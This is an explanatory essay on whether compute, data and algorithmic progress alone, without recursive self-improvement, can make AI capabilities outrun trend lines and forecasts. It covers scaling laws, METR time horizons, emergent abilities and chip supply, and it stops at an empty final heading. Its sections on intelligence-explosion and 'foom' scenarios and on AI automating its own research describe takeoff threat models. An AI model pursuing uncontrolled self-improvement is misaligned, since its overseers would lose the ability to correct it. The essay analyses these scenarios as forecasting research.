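# Rapid AI progress from compute, data and algorithms without recursive self-improvement

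## What the question is and the terms it needs

AI systems have become far more capable over the past fifteen years, mostly because developers have bought more computing power, gathered more data and found better algorithms. Many people who expect very powerful AI soon also expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research behind their own successors and so speed up further progress. The question is how far compute, data and algorithms can take AI without recursive self-improvement, including whether they can push capabilities past what trend lines and forecasters predict, even if growth in these inputs slows, and whether the result would have large consequences.

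People in this debate tend to confuse three claims: that AI progress is fast, that it is faster than its past trend, and that AI doing AI research is the cause. Evidence for one claim often does little to support the others. An ability that keeps doubling every seven months, as it has in the past, is growing fast but no faster than its trend, and a trend can steepen because a company bought more chips or found a new training method.

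### Compute, data and algorithms

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. It is first trained on text cut into short fragments called tokens. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of repetitions, the model can continue almost any text and has learned grammar, facts and some reasoning. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024 with o1-preview and o1-mini, get much more of this later training and work through a problem at length before answering.

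Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, meaning additions and multiplications). For the text-prediction stage, engineers use a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to produce the guess and about four more to work out the adjustments. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Doubling the tokens doubles the compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research group that tracks the industry, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, a year since 2020. Developers achieved this by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying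 better chips.

Besides added compute, AI advances through algorithmic progress, which means any improvement in methods or data that gives the same capability for less compute. The quantity of data is therefore counted under training compute, and its quality under algorithmic progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year.

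Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes effective compute as training compute multiplied by the "compute multipliers" that researchers discover. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and better methods make each operation worth six of last year's, effective compute grows thirtyfold, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude. This figure is rough because it combines two estimates made on different sets of models. It also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one, which may be false.

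### Two measures of capability

Any single test of AI, or benchmark, can distinguish between models for only a short time, because weak models all score near zero and strong models all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. The method, which Ho and colleagues developed, gives each model a capability (c) and each benchmark a difficulty (d) and a slope (s), which is how quickly scores rise with capability around that difficulty. The expected score is σ(s × (c − d)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The values of c, d and s are chosen to best fit the recorded scores, which in the original study covered about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. The models need not all have taken the same tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. An ECI point has no meaning outside the index, and a developer can raise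 a model's score by tuning it to do well on popular benchmarks without making it better at much else.

The time horizon has a more intuitive unit. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest took a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Others took nine minutes (fixing the input files of a molecular simulation) or eight hours (writing custom graphics-chip code to speed up a program that tests trading strategies). METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts, with researchers' estimates filling the gaps. It then ran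 each model about eight times per task, recorded success or failure, and fitted a curve for each model:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

In this formula, p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted to the data. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the same fit implies a success rate of about 20% on tasks of just under four hours. Across models released from 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months.

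The name "time horizon" misleads people into thinking that a model with a two-hour horizon can work unattended for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. The tasks used to measure horizons are mostly self-contained software work that a computer can grade. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use that depends on vision.

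Estimates for individual models are also imprecise. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The growth rate is more certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. On the suite METR used until the spring of 2026, readings above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving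 rapidly*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Equal steps on these scales may not be equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units. If so, whether a curve looks straight or bent depends partly on the choice of scale, and anyone who claims that progress has accelerated should name the scale they used.

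### The idea of a feedback loop

The statistician I. J. Good described how AI might improve itself in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Suppose a machine could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

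The argument includes no estimate of how fast the process would go. It also relies on each improvement leaving the next one within reach, but research in many fields gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Whether the process explodes or peters out depends on whether the machines' ability grows faster than the difficulty of improving them.

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and their posts were later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to rewrite itself could go from modest to overwhelming ability perhaps in weeks or even hours, a scenario informally called "foom". Hanson expected something closer to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes this view as one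 in which many people improve many technologies over decades, and each invention becomes a starting point for others. Hanson's view also includes feedback, since better tools help people make better tools. The two disagreed about how strong the feedback would be and whether a single system could capture most of it. They debated again in person in 2011, and in a 2013 technical report Yudkowsky recast the problem as an economic question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment".

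### What counts as self-improvement

People now use "self-improvement" for at least four different things.

| Grade | Who does the research | What happens to the pace | Does "without recursive self-improvement" exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted research | People, using AI tools | Rises by some factor | No |
| Full automation | AI systems, from idea to finished model | Rises, perhaps a great deal, and may then level off | Yes |
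| Accelerating loop (intelligence explosion) | AI systems, each generation better at research than the last | Keeps rising, with no limit from within the loop | Yes |
| Abrupt jump ("foom") | An AI system working on itself | Most of the gain arrives within weeks or less | Yes |

Assisted research is already routine. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, lists models that train partly on text from other models, models that help to optimise the chips they run on, and OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.3-Codex was instrumental in creating itself. None of these loops was fully autonomous. In some economic models, full automation could squeeze many years of progress into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. But it need not lead to an explosion. If new ideas get harder to find quickly enough, automated researchers could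 bring one large gain and then settle at a steady pace. An explosion also need not be abrupt, because a loop can keep accelerating and still take years to do anything dramatic.

Recursive self-improvement here means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. A programmer with an AI assistant falls short of that, but the arrangement is still a weak feedback loop, and it becomes harder to classify when the assistance is very good. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's recent progress at roughly twice its earlier rate and judged that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads this as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away,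 which implies that it has not happened yet. Such progress still counts as progress without recursive self-improvement, but it is poor evidence that compute, data and human ingenuity would have done as well alone. Anyone making that stronger claim has to subtract AI's contribution.

That subtraction is difficult because uplift differs from the speed-up of overall progress. Uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise their users' output, but progress also depends on compute for experiments, and part of each year's gain comes from larger training runs. Cotra estimates that to double the overall pace, AI assistance would have to speed up researchers' own work four- to ninefold at the start, and by more later.

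In another feedback loop, better models earn revenue that pays for chips to train still better models. This doesn't require any AI system to do research, and carmakers and chipmakers have reinvested their earnings in much the same way for generations. The loop is also slow because it depends on customers, investors and construction; Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. The phrase "without recursive self-improvement" does not exclude this loop, which counts as one of the ordinary reasons compute grows.

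### Three tests of outrunning a forecast

The most mechanical test is to fit a trend line to past scores and check whether new models score above it. Another is to compare the outcome with forecasters' expectations, which may already have allowed for a change in the trend. A third is to choose a capability and check whether it arrived sooner than people predicted.

These tests can give different answers for the same result. In January 2026 Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours, but recent growth looked faster, so the median forecast was 24. If the best model had ended the year at 22 hours, it would have been above the trend line but below the forecast. With horizons doubling every 212 days, 22 hours is about a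 month ahead of 20 and a little under a month behind 24, and both gaps are much smaller than the error on any single estimate. In fact Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by February, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and by March Cotra expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

Progress came earlier than forecast in a different series, which measures how long a task a model can do without first writing out any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates this horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released later in 2026. The same forecasters had used data up to April 2026 to predict that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

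All three tests depend on choices made beforehand. Time horizons began to grow faster in 2024, so a trend line fitted only to the years since then is harder to exceed than one fitted from 2019. The choice of task matters even more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with the length of tasks that AI completes in real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's, so a model can be ahead of its trend on METR's tasks and well behind the same extrapolation in real work.

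Ho and colleagues showed on simulated data that their method could reliably detect a doubling in the rate of AI progress within two to three months. They proposed it as an early warning of AI improving itself, but capability scores alone are not enough to tell whether faster progress came from self-improvement, a sudden increase in compute or a human discovery.

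## Theory of how capability can speed up while its inputs slow down

### Scaling laws and diminishing returns

During the text-prediction stage of training, developers track the loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts. For each token it equals −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and developers average it over many tokens. Perfect prediction would bring the loss to zero. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell with training compute along a power law:

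L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the compute used to train a model of the best size for that amount of compute, and C₀ is a constant. Because the exponent is small, loss falls slowly as compute grows. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.4%, and each tenfold increase lowers it by about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude, so a laboratory could use small training runs to predict the loss of a much larger one.

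Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and separated the effect of the number of parameters (N) from that of the number of training tokens (D):

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 estimates how unpredictable text would be even for an ideal model, so no amount of compute can push the loss below it.

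The two teams disagreed about how to use more compute. Given ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on 1.8 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended multiplying both by about 3.2. To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. This gain counts as algorithmic progress because it came from dividing roughly the same compute differently between model size and training data.

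The coefficients are approximate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published figures less accurate. The corrected fit agreed with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods in favouring increasing model size and data about equally.

Returns diminish under this formula too. A model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its tokens would need a hundred times the compute, and its loss would be 1.81, compared with Chinchilla's 1.94. Another hundredfold increase in compute would bring the loss to 1.75.

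The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that scaling curves, which many people cite as proof that scaling works, show extremely poor returns on resources. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the exponent Kaplan and colleagues found for how loss falls with compute implies that compute must grow as the twentieth power of accuracy. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. When OpenAI introduced o1, it published a chart in which accuracy on competition mathematics rose in a straight line against compute on a logarithmic axis, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute again. Ord adds that better algorithms reduce the compute required by a constant factor each year without making the curve any less steep.

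In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted how fast loss falls with more data, using two properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much extra context reduces uncertainty about the next token. Their formula has no adjustable parameters and closely matched training runs on two collections of text. If it also holds for frontier models, the slow improvement with data comes largely from language itself, which may be why the curve is so hard to change.

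Ord's arithmetic is right, but the twentieth power depends on measuring progress by total loss, most of which no model can remove. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula puts that irreducible part at 1.69. Under their formula, halving the gap between the loss and 1.69 takes about a hundred times more compute, which is still expensive but far less than the millionfold increase implied by the twentieth power.

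The more important reply is that loss doesn't measure usefulness. At a loss of 1.94, a model gives the correct next token a typical probability of 14%, and at 1.81 about 16%. Users care whether the program runs or the proof is correct, and the scaling laws don't determine how quickly that improves as the loss falls. Ord accepts this, and notes that financial returns could grow much faster than technical measures of quality. Progress can also be steady over time despite poor returns per unit of compute, as long as developers keep multiplying the compute.

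### What a partial slowdown costs

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic progress contributes another factor of three, so that effective compute grows fifteenfold. If the growth factor for compute halves to 2.5, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. After three years, it has grown 422-fold instead of 3,375-fold, or about 2.6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) instead of 3.5. If capability rises by a similar amount with each OOM, as the straight lines on logarithmic charts suggest, progress is about a quarter slower.

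| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Effective compute after three years | OOMs a year | Years to reach 3,375-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 3,375× | 1.18 | 3.0 |
| 2.5× | 3× | 422× | 0.88 | 4.0 |
| 2.5× | 2× | 125× | 0.70 | 5.0 |
| None | 3× | 27× | 0.48 | 7.4 |

The third row shows the case where slower growth in compute also slows the discovery of better algorithms, since researchers need compute for their experiments. Progress is then about 40% slower. Even if compute stopped growing, better algorithms would produce in a little over seven years the same progress that both inputs together produce in three.

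So a partial slowdown has a smaller effect than one would expect from the raw multiples, but it is still a slowdown. Capability can speed up at the same time only if effective compute starts to produce more capability than before or some input missing from the calculation is growing quickly.

### How fewer errors become longer tasks

One candidate is the length of task that a model can finish. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole. The chance of success is then pⁿ. Setting it to one half gives the length at which the model succeeds half the time:

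n = ln 0.5 / ln p

The model can manage 69 steps at 99% reliability per step, 138 at 99.5%, and 693 at 99.9%. When mistakes are rare, the number of steps is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. On a test of single steps, improving from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point, although the model can now do tasks ten times as long.

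In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used this derivation to argue that short tests can make progress appear to stall while the economic value of models is still rising fast. They then measured how long models could keep going on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn it received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

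Almost all the models did the first step nearly perfectly, but accuracy for even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones in the same family, although the smaller ones could also do each step. Most of the benefit of the extra size would not have shown up on a single-step test.

The models' accuracy also fell as the task went on, contrary to the formula's assumption of a constant error rate. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Very large models did well with a long, correct history, but they too made more mistakes after seeing errors. With reasoning mode on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 no longer depended on earlier errors.

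Reasoning also increased the number of additions that models could do in a single turn. Without it, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters failed beyond about six. GPT-5 with reasoning reached 2,176 at 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one error per 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one per 1,900, so their per-step accuracy would have differed by roughly 0.04 percentage points.

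An ordinary computer program could do these sums without error, and real work requires choices that the test leaves out. Sinha and colleagues describe success on the test as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Still, the result supports their main point that small gains in reliability can make a large difference to what a model can finish.

None of this explains growth faster than the trend. If the error rate halves every seven months, task length doubles every seven months, which is a steady exponential. If the error rate falls as a power of effective compute, as the loss does, then task length rises as a power of effective compute and grows more slowly when effective compute does. In the illustrative case above, cutting growth in effective compute from 15-fold to 7.5-fold a year would lengthen a doubling time of seven months to a little over nine.

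### How progress can beat a trend without a feedback loop

Growth above trend needs something more, and at least four mechanisms could supply it without any AI system doing research.

#### A new input that starts small

Developers can quickly multiply an input they have barely used, because multiplying a small amount takes few additional resources. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a clear example. OpenAI's o1 did far better than its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, on science and mathematics questions, and Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the improvement to reasoning training rather than a large increase in training compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues call RL the new scaling frontier in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*.

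Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute on pretraining (the text-prediction stage) and 1 unit on RL. A year later, it uses 500 units on pretraining and 100 on RL. Total compute has grown 5.9-fold, only slightly more than the fivefold growth it would have had without RL, but the compute that drives reasoning ability has grown a hundredfold. A forecaster who tracked only total compute would miss most of the change.

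The extra speed cannot last. The ratio of RL to pretraining grows 20-fold a year, so RL closes a hundredfold gap in about a year and a half (ln 100 / ln 20 ≈ 1.5). At that point each uses about 1,200 units, and RL makes up half the budget. RL can then keep growing a hundredfold a year only if the whole budget soon grows nearly as fast.

In 2025 Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* projected a similar course for real models. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, reasoning training typically used 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, while the largest training runs exceeded 10²⁶. Compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that pace it could catch up with the largest runs as early as 2026, and its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year.

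Users also have to pay for some of the benefit each time they run a model. Ord has argued that reasoning models owe most of their gains to writing many more tokens per answer, which makes each answer more expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the price of any given level of capability falls quickly. It adds that the evidence on RL scaling is thin, that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and its successor o3, and that RL lets models do some things they could not have done with any amount of extra computation per answer. If so, RL does more than shift costs from developers to users, though the boost still ends when RL stops growing faster than everything else.

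The same arithmetic applies to any total whose parts grow at different rates. Todd's 2026 essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives OpenAI's revenue growth as three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's as tenfold. As Anthropic's share of their combined revenue rises, the combined growth rate rises too, even if neither company's own rate does.

#### A one-off increase in spending

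A developer can also produce a jump in capability by spending much more on one model than the trend suggests. At fifteenfold growth a year, a training run with five times the expected compute delivers about seven months of progress early. To stay seven months ahead, the developer has to keep spending five times as much as the old trend. If later budgets return to the old path, the trend catches up and the apparent acceleration disappears.

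Todd considers this one of the two most likely explanations for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring of 2026. On Anthropic's own capability index, the model appeared to make about six months of progress in two months. It cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times larger. The other is chance, as a single model is weak evidence of a new trend.

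#### Error correction

The step formula assumes that one mistake ruins a task. People who do long projects make mistakes often, but they notice and fix most of them. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps. If it fixes none of them, it has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. If it fixes half, it has the same chance on a task of 138 steps. The length rises to 693 steps if it fixes 90%, and to about 6,900 if it fixes 99%. Fixing 99% of mistakes therefore makes the task a hundred times longer, even though the model still makes a mistake on 1% of steps.

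When a model makes fewer mistakes and also repairs a larger share of them, the gains multiply. If it halves both its error rate and the share of mistakes it fails to repair, it can do tasks four times as long. A trend fitted when models rarely corrected themselves would underestimate task length once models learned to do so. But if both rates keep halving at regular intervals, task length still grows exponentially, at a faster but constant rate. For the growth rate to keep rising, the rate of unrepaired mistakes must fall by a larger percentage in each interval.

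Todd reports a common argument that a model with the general planning and correction skills needed for tasks of several weeks should also be able to do tasks of several months, so time horizons should eventually grow faster than exponentially. A reader of the essay objected that human careers do not work that way, since a junior programmer who can deliver a feature in a few weeks with little supervision is not necessarily ready to plan and lead a project of a million lines of code. They disagree about whether long tasks mostly require more of the same work or new skills. Sinha and colleagues' experiment cannot settle this because its longer tasks are, by design, just more additions.

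#### Thresholds of usefulness

Capability can also stay on trend while its consequences jump. Suppose a firm can hand a 200-step job to AI only if the AI completes it at least 80% of the time. A model that is 99% reliable per step finishes the job 13% of the time. At 99.5% reliability, the figure is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 82%. Only the third model is reliable enough for the firm to use. If many firms have similar requirements, demand for AI may rise suddenly without any break in the benchmark trend. A forecaster could then predict the trend correctly and still expect AI to take over a particular kind of work much later than it does.

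### Emergent abilities

Researchers have disagreed about whether abilities also appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of simple arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jump came at about 10²³ FLOP. The threshold therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and better data or training can lower it.

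Another example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when shown one solved case, and its developers suspected that the model's design was to blame. But Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design by using about eight times as much compute.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a sum has a five-digit answer and earns credit only when every digit is right, a model's score is roughly p⁵, where p is its chance of getting each digit right. The score is 3% when p is 50%, 33% when p is 80%, and 77% when p is 95%. Gradual improvement per digit therefore looks like a sudden jump in the score. This is the step formula again, with the length fixed and the reliability changing.

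Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jump disappeared. When they kept the strict marking but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored slightly above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods: all-or-nothing matching of the answer, and multiple choice with no credit for a near miss. The researchers also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more harshly.

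Later experiments suggest that scoring is not the whole explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on MMLU and on C-Eval, another exam benchmark, starts to rise only after the loss falls below a certain level. The paper checks this with two gradual measures as well as accuracy. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in the random numbers used in training. On an addition task, these models fall into separate clusters of good and bad performers, even under a gradual measure. In such cases, a larger model may simply have a better chance of ending up in the good cluster.

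The dispute matters less for forecasting than it seems. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that someone with the right measurements could often have predicted that an ability would appear. But strict scoring often matches real use, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. What people can do with a model can therefore change suddenly even when the underlying progress is smooth, and forecasters who track only the final score will still be surprised.

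### Predicting test scores from compute

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse as the models improved at predicting text. Small changes in the set-up could make a smooth curve irregular.

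Other teams have had more success. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Apple that predicted benchmark accuracy directly from training compute, without using the loss, for models of up to 17 billion parameters. The team fitted the formula −ln Q = A / C^α, where Q is accuracy corrected for guessing, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. From runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, they predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger with an average error of about two percentage points over 12 benchmarks. The error on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 5.6 points. But a 6.7-fold increase is little more than a year's growth in compute at the fivefold rate, and the team kept the data and training method fixed.

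*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained to predict each model's later scores from its earlier ones. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an overview of this research, loss corresponds closely to capability across changes in model size and design as long as the training data stay the same. Frontier developers change their data all the time, so forecasts across several generations of models can't rely on that correspondence.

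Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested whether predictions remain accurate after such changes. Using several thousand models, they estimated the score that only the best 2% exceed at each level of pretraining compute, once any further training is included. They fitted the curve to older models and checked it on newer ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Mathematics was the main exception, because newer models kept scoring higher with the same pretraining compute, so a forecast based on that compute alone would have been too low. Mathematics was also one of the subjects in which training after pretraining made the most difference.

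## Records of compute, chips, money and data

How far AI can go without improving itself depends partly on how fast compute, chips, money and data grow. Most public estimates of this growth come from Epoch AI, which compiles them from model papers, company accounts, satellite images and building permits. The rates given here come from its November 2026 dashboard and the studies behind it.

| Input | Growth a year | Period |
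|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5× | Since 2020 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | Recent years |
| Length of their training runs | 1.4× | Since 2020 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× (about 6× in 2023) | Since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | Since 2023 |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3× | Since August 2024 |
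| Capital spending by five big technology companies | 1.7× | Since 2023 |

Growth in compute is roughly growth in spending multiplied by growth in performance per dollar. Performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49, so spending growth of 3.5 times on the largest training runs gives compute growth of about 5.2 times, while spending growth of 1.7 times across the industry gives about 2.5 times. Training compute has outgrown the supply of chips mainly because developers have raised spending on their largest runs about twice as fast as the industry has raised its capital spending. This difference cannot last forever, since the largest runs use the same supply of chips as the rest of the industry.

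### Training compute

When a developer publishes how many parameters a model has and how many tokens it was trained on, anyone can work out its training compute. Otherwise, researchers estimate it from the hardware. For example, 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in two months at 30% of their peak speed.

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI found that training compute for notable AI models of all kinds had grown 4.1× a year since 2010 (90% confidence interval: 3.7× to 4.6×). Compute for notable language models grew faster, at 9.5× a year from 2017, because the early ones used much less compute than the biggest systems in other fields. The largest language models caught up around mid-2020, and their compute then grew about 5× a year.

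The estimated training compute of GPT-4 also fits the trend. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and growth of four- to fivefold a year from there implies 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But OpenAI never published the model's size or training data, so this check compares one estimate with another.

There is less evidence for the past two years. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× for the fivefold annual trend. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is growth of about 4.3× a year since GPT-3; fivefold growth would have led to about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than the earlier GPT-4.5, probably because OpenAI didn't want to spend the extra time needed to scale up the later stages of training,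 according to Epoch AI. The claim that training compute is still growing fivefold a year in late 2026 is therefore largely an extrapolation.

Epoch AI also broke down the growth in compute since 2018, which was 4.2× a year in the models it studied. The number of chips per run grew 1.69× a year, the speed of each chip 1.41×, and the length of the run 1.53×. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 41% of the growth, faster chips for 27% and longer runs for 33%. The three rates multiply to 3.6 instead of 4.2 because many models lack data for at least one of them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports a similar balance for hardware alone. The performance of the leading machines grew 2.5× a year, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6×.

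### Chip supply

Chip companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the numbers from revenue, prices and analysts' reports. It converts each type of chip into H100-equivalents based on its peak speed relative to the H100. For most estimates, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom. The totals include chips that buyers have not yet installed, and real workloads rarely reach peak speed.

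In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5× a year. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of shipments of Google's own chips, called TPUs, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

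A lull would fit the record of chip prices. Epoch AI divided the computing power sold each quarter by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Growth averaged 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, but data from a short period can make it look much faster or slower.

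### How long laboratories can outgrow the supply

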